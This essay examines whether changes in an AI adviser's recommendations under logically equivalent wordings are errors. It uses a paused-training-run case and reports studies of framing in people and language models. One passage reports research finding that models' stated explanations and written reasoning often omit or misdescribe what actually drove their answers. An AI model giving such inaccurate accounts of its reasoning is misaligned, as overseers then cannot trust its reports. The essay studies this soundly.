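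Bad redescriptions would be easier to identify if they led to a loss that an observer could measure. The money-pump argument is meant to show such a loss for cyclical preferences. Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip. He would pay a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to stay home instead. If someone then offers him mountaineering again, staying home becomes cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with his original trip and less money. Broome replied that the trader has cheated by changing what Maurice holds, because staying home was not cowardly when he paid for it. Filipović doubts that this is cheating, but agrees that the argument works only if the outcomes are things people can trade, such as a trip or an evening at home. Anyone who uses a money pump to condemn Maurice therefore already assumes that cowardice is not part of the outcome.

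### Asking whether the chooser cares

James Dreier thought that Broome's remedies restricted people too much. In *Rational Preference* (1996), as Mamou and Filipović both describe it, he proposed instead to find out whether the chooser really cares about the difference. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, they are irrational. If he minds being a coward, he should also prefer staying home without cowardice, as when the alternative is Rome, to mountaineering. He can never act on this preference, because no real choice includes both options, but he can imagine them and ask himself which he would like better. Transitivity requires him to prefer staying home, so it still restricts what he can rationally prefer.

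Mamou gives two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because she is homesick in Rome whenever she could have stayed home. She doesn't prefer any version of staying home to mountaineering, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her choices seem just as reasonable. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she also happens to prefer staying home, when the alternative is Rome, to mountaineering. She passes the test, but this preference doesn't explain her choices, which still come from her feelings about Rome.

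Dreier has a fairly good answer to Mauricette's case. She values Rome differently depending on the alternative, so Rome is the option to split in two. Her ranking, from highest to lowest, is then Rome when the alternative is mountaineering, mountaineering, home, and Rome when the alternative is home. We can ask whether she has the imaginary preferences that go with that ranking. Mamou anticipates a reply like this and objects that people would have to check every such comparison before claiming to be rational. Even then, somebody would have to know which comparison explains the choice.

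As Filipović argues, Herb is a harder case for Dreier. He might sincerely prefer Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen, and have all the other imaginary preferences the test requires. He would then pass the test, but his investments would be no more sensible than before.

Asking what the chooser cares about raises a further problem when the chooser is an adviser. Maurice has to live with his own feelings, so feeling cowardly can make his weekend worse, but a language model doesn't have to live with the paused run. Sincerity might excuse an odd choice in someone's private life. But even if the model had a stable and sincere preference for resuming under one wording and holding under the other, that preference would give the developer no reason to do either. A difference has to matter for the person who takes the advice and the others it affects.

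### Like cases in law

Lawyers have had a similar dispute about the maxim that courts should treat like cases alike. H. L. A. Hart noted in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the maxim is empty until somebody establishes which similarities and differences are relevant. Peter Westen went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), arguing that the maxim is unnecessary even then. He reasoned that any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so calling them alike for a legal purpose means that some rule prescribes the same treatment for both. Anyone who has that rule can apply it to each person separately, without comparing them.

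Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *In Defense of Equality* (1983) that the idea of equality is useful in itself because it creates a presumption of equal treatment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat people differently. A court that has to justify each distinction will probably make fewer arbitrary ones than a court that only has to justify each decision. But the presumption doesn't determine which justifications are good enough.

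People also often know which differences are relevant without knowing how to decide each case, contrary to what Westen's dilemma assumes. The bail experiment exposed errors although nobody knew which suspects the model should have released. An evaluator may be quite sure that switching from "20 per cent chance of an incident" to "80 per cent chance of none" should not change the advice, without knowing whether the developer should hold or resume. The standard for comparing cases does come from elsewhere, as Westen said, but comparing them can reveal mistakes that nobody would find by looking at one case at a time.

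### Reasons that a model supplies afterwards

Suppose someone asks the model that changed its advice on the paused run to explain why, and it replies that developers who quote the chance of success probably trust their repaired safeguards, so the true risk is likely lower than the stated one. This could be a good reason, since a speaker's choice of words can carry information. It could also be a plausible explanation that the model produced only because it was asked for one, and that played no part in the recommendation. Whether a reason is good is a separate question from whether it affected the recommendation, and experiments have so far produced more evidence about the latter.

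*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

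Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning mentions what changed the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it.

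*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests models on pairs of questions closer to those an evaluator of advice would use. Models were asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, along with similar comparisons of dates and places. Sometimes a model systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. In some cases, the two arguments relied on different facts or different standards of comparison. In the revised version, the rate of these systematic contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

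These low rates don't conflict with the high ones that Chen and colleagues found. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all pairs of questions, whereas Chen and colleagues looked only at answers that a hint had already changed. A model may rarely contradict itself on matters of fact and still usually fail to mention an improper influence when one sways it. The high rates are more worrying for strategic advice, because it is easier to make a respectable argument for either side of a strategic question than of a question about size.

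Models can sometimes describe the trade-offs behind their recommendations. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on examples of choices between options such as flats, loans and holidays. The choices followed randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light counts against quiet surroundings, but the examples never stated those weights. When the models were asked how much weight they gave each attribute, their reports imperfectly tracked the weights their choices revealed. Further training made the reports more accurate, including for choices outside that training, so this ability may improve. An evaluator would have to measure the rates again, because newer models have since replaced the ones in all four studies.

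Testing what a model's stated reason implies is often easier than looking inside the model. Suppose a model says it recommended resuming because the wording suggested a confident developer. If so, the wording should stop affecting the recommendation once the prompt explains that software picked the wording at random. If the recommendation still flips with the wording, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If it no longer flips, the result supports the stated reason.

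A reason could pass the test and still be a bad one. Herb's choices would follow his stated feelings perfectly, and a model could give worse advice to people with foreign names and accurately report doing so. A model might also give a good reason that had no influence on its advice. The change in advice would then be right by luck and might not recur in the next similar case.

### Judging relevance before seeing the answers

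None of these proposals supplies a formal rule for separating good changes from bad ones. Transitivity and description invariance apply only after someone decides what counts as the same option. Broome's remedies depend on judgements about what is worth caring about. Dreier's test requires no such judgements, but Herb passes it. Filipović concludes more generally that limits based on the chooser's own interests will be too permissive, and that stricter limits need a further theory of which interests count. Filipović would rather keep the options coarse and give up transitivity as a universal requirement, so that Maurice's cycle is rational as it stands and Herb's need not be. But this approach also requires judging Maurice's and Herb's reasons.

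For the paused-run case, someone has to say that the chance of an incident matters and that the choice between two equivalent ways of stating that chance doesn't, at least when the wording carries no information. These are claims about training runs and the people an incident would harm. Most people would accept them, but they don't follow from logic.

A defensible test has to declare which differences between prompts are relevant before the evaluator sees the model's answers. The timing of this judgement matters as much as its content, because two prompts always differ in something, such as their length or the order of the options. An evaluator who has already seen the answers can pick whichever difference makes the model look reasonable, or dismiss a relevant one to make it look erratic. A fluent model makes this easier by suggesting differences that could justify its answers.

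An early judgement can still be mistaken. An evaluator who had never thought of cowardice would mark Maurice as inconsistent, and Maurice's explanation would be a good reason to change the standard. But the evaluator should then test the new standard on new questions. If it is only used to rescore the old answers, Herb could also ask for the standard to be changed to fit his answers.

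## Information carried by the choice of words

A person's choice of words often carries information. An evaluator who has to list the relevant differences in advance will probably leave out the difference between "20 per cent chance of an incident" and "80 per cent chance of no incident", which is right only if the wording carries no information. Sher and McKenzie (2006) developed this idea into an account of framing effects in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Information leakage is what a listener can infer from a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions. It can justify a framing effect only if speakers word things differently in different circumstances and those circumstances matter to the listener's decision.

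### Cups, research teams and basketball players

A four-ounce measuring cup holding two ounces of water is both half full and half empty. According to McKenzie and colleagues, people are more likely to call it half empty if it started full than if it started empty. Listeners who are told that somebody described a glass as half empty after the amount of water had changed tend to guess that it used to be full. They draw a weaker inference from "half full", which makes sense because people usually describe containers by how full they are, so the less usual "half empty" is more informative.

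Sher and McKenzie also tested this without asking anyone what they inferred. Each participant sat in front of two clear plastic cups, one full of water and one empty, and poured water from the full cup into the empty one until both held the same amount. The experimenters asked half of the participants to place "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table and the other half to place "a half-full cup" there. Either cup fit either description, but participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had originally been full than those asked for a half-full cup.

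Wording can also reveal what a speaker thinks of something. In an experiment by Duchon and colleagues, people acting as a research supervisor gave a team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie then asked other participants to describe a team's record to a manager, after reading that its members and achievements were either remarkably impressive or remarkably unimpressive. Participants were more likely to report the number of successes, rather than failures, when the team was impressive. A manager who hears about 30 successes therefore has some reason to think better of the team than one who hears about 20 failures.

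None of this proves that the inferences cause the framing effect. The supervisors might have drawn a sensible conclusion about the team and, separately, responded favorably to the word "successful". Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) separated the inference from the wording in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*. They asked 414 students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team and gave them a high-school player's file.

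One group read either that the player made 40 per cent of his shots or that he missed 60 per cent, and rated his value to the team on a scale from 0 to 10. A second group read the same files but estimated how often a typical player scores. Each student in a third group received one of these estimates as background information, together with both figures for the player, and then rated him. Students in the third group therefore all read the same wording about the player, and differed only in whether their estimate came from somebody who had read "made" or "missed".

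| Group | "Made 40%" | "Missed 60%" |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the player after reading one figure | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimated a typical player's scoring rate | 42% | 49% |
| Rated the player after reading both figures and an estimate | 5.50 | 4.46 |

The inferences alone produced a gap of about one point, compared with one and a half points for the wording itself, and the difference was not statistically significant. So an inference about what is typical was enough to create a framing effect, at least in this study. The evidence is weakest that the wording changed what students inferred. The seven-point difference in their estimates was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when Leong and colleagues included eight students they had excluded for repeating the player's own figures. The file also called the player's record "quite unusual", which probably encouraged students to wonder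 whether it was unusually good or unusually bad.

In the first experiment, knowledge of basketball made no significant difference to the effect of the wording, although the students had only rated their own knowledge on a four-point scale. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball were much less affected by "made" and "missed", but were as affected as anyone by the wording of a medical treatment's results. Presumably they already knew how often players score, so they learned less from the wording. If this explanation is right, an AI adviser that knows the usual results of safety tests should learn less from a developer's wording than a newcomer would.

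In two experiments with 1,593 participants, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that people who were better at working out what a speaker implies were more likely to show a framing effect. This is some evidence against the view that framing effects come from careless reading. But in earlier work that Holmes and colleagues describe, participants who identified the suggestive sentences in a report as what had influenced them showed weaker effects than those who did not. Perhaps people pick up an implication without noticing it, and discount it once they notice.

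### When the wording is no longer informative

A listener who treats a speaker's wording as evidence should ignore it when it carries no information. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants. In some, they made the speaker seem less free to choose between the two descriptions. In others, they made the speaker and listener competitors instead of cooperators, so the listener had less reason to trust hints in the wording.

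Competition consistently reduced the framing effect. Limiting the speaker's choice did so only occasionally, mostly when the same participants saw both versions. *Friend or Foe?* (Leong and McKenzie, 2018) reported an earlier experiment with similar results for both speakers and listeners. When their interests diverged, speakers no longer chose their wording consistently, and listeners no longer drew different inferences from different wordings.

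These results give mixed support to the leakage account. People evidently adjust to a speaker's motives, as they should if they treat wording as a hint. But wording gives no hint when the speaker cannot choose it, so on a strict version of the account the framing effect should also have shrunk in the experiments where the speaker had no choice. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that competition prompts people to think about the wording more readily than a limit on the speaker's freedom does. Part of the framing effect may also have nothing to do with leakage.

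### The disease problem

The account fits descriptions of a single thing, such as a player or a treatment, but it doesn't clearly extend to choices between a certain option and a gamble. In the disease problem, one version describes both programmes in terms of lives saved, and the other describes both in terms of deaths. A speaker who talks about lives saved might be revealing optimism, but it isn't clear what the optimism is about. To justify the swing towards the certain programme, the wording would have to carry information that favours this programme over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues, who otherwise defend the account, write that nobody has established this, although they mention some suggestive findings.

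A rival explanation attributes the framing effect to incomplete wording. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, whereas both outcomes of the gamble are described for all 600 people. When the psychologist Anton Kühberger told participants that under the certain programme 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the framing effect disappeared. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* likewise reports that adding the missing half of the description changes the effect radically. But a more recent replication is titled *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. Incomplete wording may well account for some of the framing effect, but apparently not all of it.

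An evaluator therefore can't excuse every framing effect as information leakage. The evaluator has to identify what the wording reveals and show that it is relevant to the choice.

### How much one word should move the adviser

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large a change the wording could justify. Suppose the risk of resuming the paused run depends on containment, the safeguards that keep the model inside its restricted environment. Resuming carries a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident if containment is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak. The adviser considers strong and weak containment equally likely, so the average risk is 20 per cent.

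The developer has tested the safeguards and can report the result as "80% of tests passed" or "20% failed". The adviser has already allowed for the test result itself, so only the wording is new. Suppose that developers write "passed" with probability 0.7 when containment is strong and 0.4 when it is weak. If the adviser reads "passed", then

P(strong | "passed") = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.636

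and the chance of an incident is 0.636 × 10 + 0.364 × 30, or about 17.3 per cent.

| What the adviser has read | Chance that containment is strong | Chance of an incident | Expected loss from resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wording yet | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| "80% of tests passed" | 63.6% | 17.3% | 17.3 |
| "20% failed" | 33.3% | 23.3% | 23.3 |

The expected loss from holding is still 15, so the adviser should recommend holding in every row. The wording justifies changing the estimate by a few points, but not changing the advice. An adviser that switched its recommendation to resuming because it read "passed" would be making an unwarranted change, even though the word is real evidence.

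The adviser should switch only if the chance of an incident falls below 15 per cent, which happens when it is more than 75 per cent sure that containment is strong, or odds of better than 3 to 1. Since the adviser started at even odds, the wording would have to be more than three times as likely under strong containment as under weak. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, it is only 1.75 times as likely.

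The threefold threshold depends on the starting point. If the adviser's estimate had been 17 per cent before it read the wording, the odds of strong containment would have been 65 to 35. "Passed" would then have lowered the estimate to 14.7 per cent and made resuming the better choice, while holding would have remained better after "failed". The recommendation should then change with the wording, even though the habits of speech are the same. An evaluator who wants a pair of questions that should receive the same advice should therefore avoid close decisions.

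The calculation kept the risk of holding at 5 per cent, however strong the containment. If holding instead always cut the risk to a quarter of the risk of resuming, strong containment would make holding safer too. The adviser should then switch only below 13.3 per cent, and the wording would have to be more than five times as likely under strong containment to justify switching.

Two independent cues that each multiply the odds by 1.75 would together multiply them by about 3.06, just enough to change the advice. But a developer who writes "passed" probably also writes "succeeded" and "on track" for the same reason, so the second and third positive words add little to the first. An adviser that counted each word as independent evidence would change its advice far too easily.

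### Same probabilities, different advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models change their advice when the wording changes in this way. Its benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, contains 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The user adds either that there is a 60 per cent chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome, or a 40 per cent chance that it will not, and asks what to do. Each scenario came with four probabilities of success, and the models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

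Across seven models, the answer differed between the two wordings in 32.4 per cent of cases. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were very rare, at 0.63 per cent, and all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". When the user gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, the answer went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 of the 2,153 changes and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681. So about 92 per cent of the changes were a single step towards caution.

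The effect varied a lot between models. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed its answer in 63 per cent of cases, while the other six models ranged from 22 to 33 per cent. A test that counted only reversals between "yes" and "no" would have missed nearly all of these changes. Whether they matter depends on what the user does with "uncertain". Someone who invests only after a clear "yes" will keep the money whether the answer is "uncertain" or "no", so a change from "yes" to "uncertain" is more likely to affect their decision than a change from "uncertain" to "no".

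Zhang and colleagues checked whether they were just measuring random variation. They rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and gave both versions to three of the models, three times each. Answers disagreed 7.1 per cent of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3 per cent of the time when it differed, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect.

They then tried two remedies. One was an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the user had phrased the outcome positively or negatively, which cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2 to 22.8 per cent. The other was to replace the user's sentence with one that gives both the chance of success and the chance of failure, and the rate fell to 6.7 per cent.

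The remedy replaces both sentences with the same one, so the model receives the same text twice, and the remaining 6.7 per cent is presumably the usual variation between runs. The result shows that a developer can shield users from the effect, but not that the model has become any better at handling words. The standard sentence also puts success first, so if order influences models, the advice to every user now shifts in the same direction.

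### Whether leakage could excuse the models

The changes go in the direction the leakage account would predict. People normally talk about the chance that a plan will work. Someone who instead writes that it has a 40 per cent chance of not working may have doubts they haven't mentioned, or may know that similar plans usually do better. Either would be a reason for a little more caution.

Small hints can also matter because the scenarios omit relevant details. The user with the $20,000, for example, doesn't say how much the startup might return or how badly they would miss the money. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the scenarios have no definite right answer, and that some variation may be justified when preferences or circumstances are unclear. When a decision is close, even a weak hint can properly change the recommendation, as the calculation for the paused run showed.

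There are two reasons to doubt that this covers a third of all cases, though. First, the models were given the same sentences, yet one changed its answer nearly three times as often as another. Different background beliefs might explain some of that gap, but it is hard to think of beliefs that would explain so large a gap. Second, telling the models to disregard the wording only partly worked. A model that was deliberately using the wording as a clue could have stopped when told to, but the models still changed their answers in 22.8 per cent of cases, about three times the rate for repeated runs. Perhaps they cannot stop drawing such inferences, but then they would also draw them where they are unwarranted.

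Standardising the format can't show whether a change in the recommendation is an error, because it removes both the information in the wording and any bias the wording causes. A better test is to keep both wordings but tell the model that software chose between them at random, as in the earlier check on a model's stated reason. Any difference in its recommendations that leaked information could justify should then disappear.

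In the three-model experiment, changing the wording raised disagreement from about 7 to about 34 per cent. If telling the models that the wording was chosen at random brought disagreement back to 7 per cent, leakage could account for the whole rise, but if disagreement stayed at 34 per cent, leakage would account for none of it. A figure in between would mean that the models were responding partly to a hint and partly to the words themselves.

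Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Telling the model how the wording was chosen might affect its recommendation simply by drawing attention to the wording, so the evaluator should also include a version that says the user chose the words freely. The model might also fail to infer that randomly chosen wording is not evidence about the user's doubts. The evaluator can check this separately by asking the model how likely the user is to have doubts under each wording.

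People would probably not do very well on this test. Ghasemi and colleagues tried a milder version of it in their experiments by limiting the speaker's choice, which often made no difference. But failing the test would still be a fault in an AI adviser, because its advice to the user would depend on a random draw.

A model could also pass this test while giving the wording too much weight. Suppose it recommends resuming the paused run when given the word "passed", but stops doing so when told that the wording was random. It correctly treats wording as evidence, but under the assumed habits of speech that evidence justified an estimate of 17.3 per cent and no change of advice.

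### Test templates and real users

Nothing in the input to the models in FrameBench-HPS showed that a template had produced both versions of every question. A person given the same questions might reasonably have taken the wording as a hint. It is therefore unclear what the models' changes of advice show about how they would treat real users.

In 1987 the psychologist David Funder distinguished errors from mistakes. An error is a departure from a rational standard on material that an experimenter has constructed, while a mistake is a wrong judgement with consequences, made under natural conditions. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drawing of two tables whose tops have the same dimensions on the page, although one looks longer and narrower. The visual system interprets the drawing as a scene with depth, which causes an error here but is useful in a real room. They also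 mention a patient who lost his sight at the age of three and regained it through surgery 40 years later. He doesn't see the illusion because his visual system has trouble interpreting depth.

The patient's case suggests that a model trained to ignore wording could reach a flip rate of zero on templates by losing an ability that helps it with real people. McKenzie and colleagues go further, arguing that typical framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes. This is plausible for descriptions of a single thing, but it depends on how people talk to each other, and many of the texts an AI adviser reads come from other sources. If monitoring software always reports the share of failed tests, the wording "20% failed" gives no information about containment. An adviser that becomes more cautious because of that wording has made a mistake in Funder's sense, since a real developer might act on the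 advice.

Templates therefore can't show how an adviser performs in use. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) similarly criticize earlier research on framing in language models for relying on synthetic data, and they compare people and models on naturally occurring texts instead. To evaluate advice, we also need to know the circumstances in which people wrote the text. In the paused-run case, an evaluator would collect developers' past reports on their safeguards and compare the wording with what was later found to be true of those safeguards. This would provide true figures to replace the invented 0.7 and 0.4 in the calculation.

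Those figures might not last if developers discovered that "passed" gets a more lenient answer, because the ones with weak containment would start to write it too. Once they used it as often as everyone else, the word would carry no information and the estimate would return to 20 per cent. An adviser that still trusted the old pattern would reward developers who had learned to exploit it. Human listeners seem to guard against this, judging by how they respond to competition, and an AI adviser would need to do the same.

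Standardising the format is therefore more attractive than it might seem from the argument about leakage. It discards any information in the wording, but that information is usually worth little. In the paused-run case it is worth nothing, because the advice is the same either way. Even in the closer version, where the adviser starts at 17 per cent and "passed" rightly changes its advice, using the wording lowers the expected loss by less than 0.2 units, compared with a loss of 15 from always holding. A developer of AI advisers could reasonably give up that small reduction to avoid much larger errors.

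### Names that everyone can see

The wording discussed so far has been a message from one person to an adviser. A description that reaches many people at once can change the best choice without revealing anything about the options.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic examples in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York without having been able to agree on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Any other place would have served as well if both people had picked it. Schelling called such an obvious meeting point a focal point. Its only advantage is that each person expects the other to think of it.

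A name can work in the same way. In *Social Framing Effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Players cooperated more often when the experimenters called it the Community Game than when they called it the Stock Market Game. The difference disappeared when the players moved one after the other, and also when only one of the two controlled her own action. The name therefore seems to have changed what players expected of each other, rather than how much they wanted to cooperate. A player who wants to cooperate only if the other does has good reason to consider how the other will interpret the name.

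The paused-run case can be extended to show the effect on advice. Suppose that a rival has halted a similar run, and that holding costs society 10 units if the rival also holds but 20 if the rival resumes, because a less careful developer would then pull ahead. If r is the probability that the rival holds, the expected losses are

- resume now: 20
- hold for three months: 5 + 10r + 20(1 − r) = 25 − 10r

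The adviser should recommend holding if r, the probability that the rival holds, is above one half. Suppose both developers receive the same official notice about the halt, titled either "Joint safety pause" or "Optional delay", with the same contents under either title. If the title is "Joint safety pause", the rival will hold with probability 0.7, and holding has an expected loss of 18. If it is "Optional delay", the probability is 0.4 and the expected loss is 21. The adviser should recommend holding in the first case and resuming in the second, because the title changes what the rival will probably do, even though it doesn't change any of the outcomes.

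This only works if the rival also sees the title. If the developer had made it up just to ask the adviser, r would be the same under both titles, and the advice should be too. If an evaluator uses a pair of prompts that give the same situation different names, the prompts need to make clear who else has read the name.

### A vote on who survives

Wang and Zhang (2026) report one of the largest framing effects in language models in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. The effect depends heavily on what others are likely to do. They asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine being a living person in a vote between A and B, and to answer with a single letter. Each model answered two versions of the question 20 times each, in separate sessions.

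In the first version, everyone alive has to vote for A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than half of the people choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of their answers to the first version and 68.8 per cent to the second. The share of answers choosing B rose from 0 to 100 per cent among models from the French company Mistral. It changed least among models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, rising from 25 to 35 per cent.

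Wang and Zhang describe the two versions as logically equivalent and use a table to verify this. In the table, whoever chooses A always survives, and whoever chooses B survives if at least half of the voters choose B. This is the natural reading of both versions, but neither states it in full.

| Question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Does a voter for A survive if A wins? | Yes | Not stated |
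| Does a voter for B survive if B wins? | Not stated | Yes |
| What happens to voters for B at exactly half? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who is voting? | Every living human | Not stated |

Only the first version explicitly states that A is safe, and only the second states that everyone lives if B succeeds. A model that relied only on these explicit statements would have a reason to prefer A in the first version and B in the second. The two descriptions do not entail each other, so they are not strictly logically equivalent.

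Even if both texts had been complete, voters would not know how others would vote. A voter who cares only about surviving should choose A in either version, since A is always safe. For a voter who also cares about other people, B can be worth the risk, because one more vote might give B enough to save everyone who chose it. The likelihood of that depends on how the others vote.

With a large number of voters, n, the comparison is fairly simple. Let F be the probability that fewer than half of the others choose B, and let w be the value the voter places on a stranger's life relative to their own. Choosing B costs the voter their life with probability F. The chance that their single vote decides the matter is about f/n, where f is how densely the voter's expectations about B's share are concentrated around one half. If it does decide the matter, it saves about n/2 people. The number of voters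 cancels out, and the voter should choose B if

w × f/2 > F

Someone who values a stranger's life half as much as their own has w = 0.5. If they think B's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 per cent, f is 1.67 and F is 0.83. The left side is then 0.42, so they should choose A. If they think it is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 100 per cent, f is still 1.67 but F falls to 0.17, so they should choose B. Each result of the vote has the same consequences in both cases.

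Wording that everyone reads could produce this difference in expectations. The second version mentions that everyone will survive if B wins, which makes B look like the choice decent people would make. A model that assumed the other voters had read the same words could reasonably expect more of them to choose B. If the other voters had answered as the models did, that expectation would have been correct, and choosing B would have meant a pointless death in the first version but survival in the second.

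The models answered with single letters, so the experiment can't show whether any of them reasoned in this way. They may have just reacted to the prominence of "you will survive" in one text and "everyone will survive" in the other. Wang and Zhang also suggest that models are more sensitive to framing when they can't communicate, but this is a guess, because the experiment included no models that could.

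Telling the model how everyone else voted would separate the two explanations. The evaluator first completes both texts so that they state every outcome, then adds to each that everyone else has already voted and that 40 per cent of them chose B. One more vote can't save anybody, so A is the right choice under both wordings, and a model that still chooses B under the second has made an unwarranted change. Stating that 60 per cent chose B wouldn't separate the explanations, because everyone would then survive whatever the model chose.

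Alternatively, the votes can stay uncertain if each voter's wording is drawn separately at random and every voter knows this. A model that reads the second version then has no reason to think that the others read it too. It should expect the same share of votes for B as it would after reading the first, and give the same answer.

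## Decisions in which no option is best

Randomising the wording of a question removes any information the wording carries, but the question may still have no best answer. Description invariance also depends on the premise that one option is better than the others.

### Indifference and incomplete rankings

The classic theory of rational choice bases this premise on an axiom called completeness, which requires a chooser facing any two options to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. Exact indifference between two complicated options would be a rare coincidence, so a chooser whose preferences are complete and transitive will nearly always have a single best option.

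McKenzie and colleagues find the completeness axiom hard to defend. It implies, for example, that everyone has an exact price for a hat, preferring any larger sum to the hat and the hat to any smaller sum. They see no evidence that people have such prices and no clear argument that people should. Sher and McKenzie note in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* that some economists and philosophers also consider completeness a mathematical convenience rather than a plausible requirement of rationality.

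An incomplete ranking is easy to confuse with indifference, because in both cases the person prefers neither a nor b. One way to tell them apart is to offer a slightly improved version of a, called a+. Someone who was indifferent must prefer a+ to b, because they ranked a and b exactly equal. Someone with an incomplete ranking may prefer a+ to a and still have no preference between a+ and b.

Suppose, for example, that the certain programme in the disease problem saved 201 people instead of 200. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors would have been indifferent at 200 and would now prefer the certain programme. But someone torn between guaranteeing a rescue and giving all 600 people a chance would probably be just as torn at 201. If so, this person could pick the certain programme in one frame and the gamble in the other, and neither choice would be an error.

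### Imprecise values and conflicting values

McKenzie and colleagues give two reasons why a ranking may be incomplete. One is that the person's values are imprecise. They describe a chooser who compares items on two attributes and values one point on the first at somewhere between two and three points on the second. Such a chooser can still rank many pairs of items, but not all. If the items are flats scored for quiet and then for light, a flat at (5, 5) is better than one at (4, 6), because one extra point of light doesn't make up for a lost point of quiet. A flat at (4, 7.5) offers 2.5 extra points of light, which is within the imprecise range, so the chooser's values don't rank it against (5, 5). Raising its light score to 7.6 still leaves the two unranked. At 8.1 the gain exceeds three points, and that flat is better than the one at (5, 5).

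The other reason is a conflict between values. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who felt a duty to leave France and fight the Nazis, and a duty to stay at home and support his mother. Each duty alone gives a clear ranking, but the two rankings are opposed. Unless the student also accepts some principle for weighing the duties against each other, his values don't determine which option is better. McKenzie and colleagues admit that how to choose rationally in such a conflict is far from settled.

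People may also fail to rank two options because they lack information or can't work out the consequences. Their values might then favour one option, even though they don't know which. An adviser can help by finding the missing facts or doing the calculation, but it can't calculate for Sartre's student how much his mother matters compared with his country.

### When the cost of delay is in dispute

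In the fifth variant of the paused-run case, the people affected disagree about how bad three months of delay would be. Suppose they agree only that the harm to society would be between 10 and 20 units. If d is that harm, the expected loss from holding is 5 + d, and the loss from resuming is still 20.

| Cost of delay | Loss from holding | Loss from resuming | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 20 | Hold |
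| 15 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 20 | 25 | 20 | Resume |

A small improvement in either option doesn't settle which is better. Suppose outside monitors could, at no cost, reduce the chance of an incident on resuming from 20 to 19 per cent. Resuming would then lose 19 units, which is better than 20 but still within the range of 15 to 25 for holding. If the developer instead reduced the risk of holding from 5 to 4 per cent, holding would lose between 14 and 24 units, a range that still includes 20. Only a larger improvement would settle it, such as reducing the chance of an incident on resuming to below 15 per cent. Resuming would then be better at every cost of delay in the range.

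This depends on the dispute being about values. Suppose everyone agreed on how to measure the harm from delay, but the measurements were unfinished and every figure from 10 to 20 was equally likely. The adviser could then use the average, 15. Holding and resuming would each lose 20, and the monitors would break the tie in favour of resuming. When people disagree about how much a delay matters, the adviser can't average their figures in the same way, because deciding how much weight to give each person's view is itself a value judgement.

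Two opposite recommendations can therefore both be permissible. Someone who puts the cost of delay at 12 should hold, and someone who puts it at 18 should resume. Neither has misjudged the risks. A developer with no settled figure could do either. If it held after reading about the chance of an incident but would have resumed after reading about the chance of no incident, that wouldn't show that it had chosen badly.

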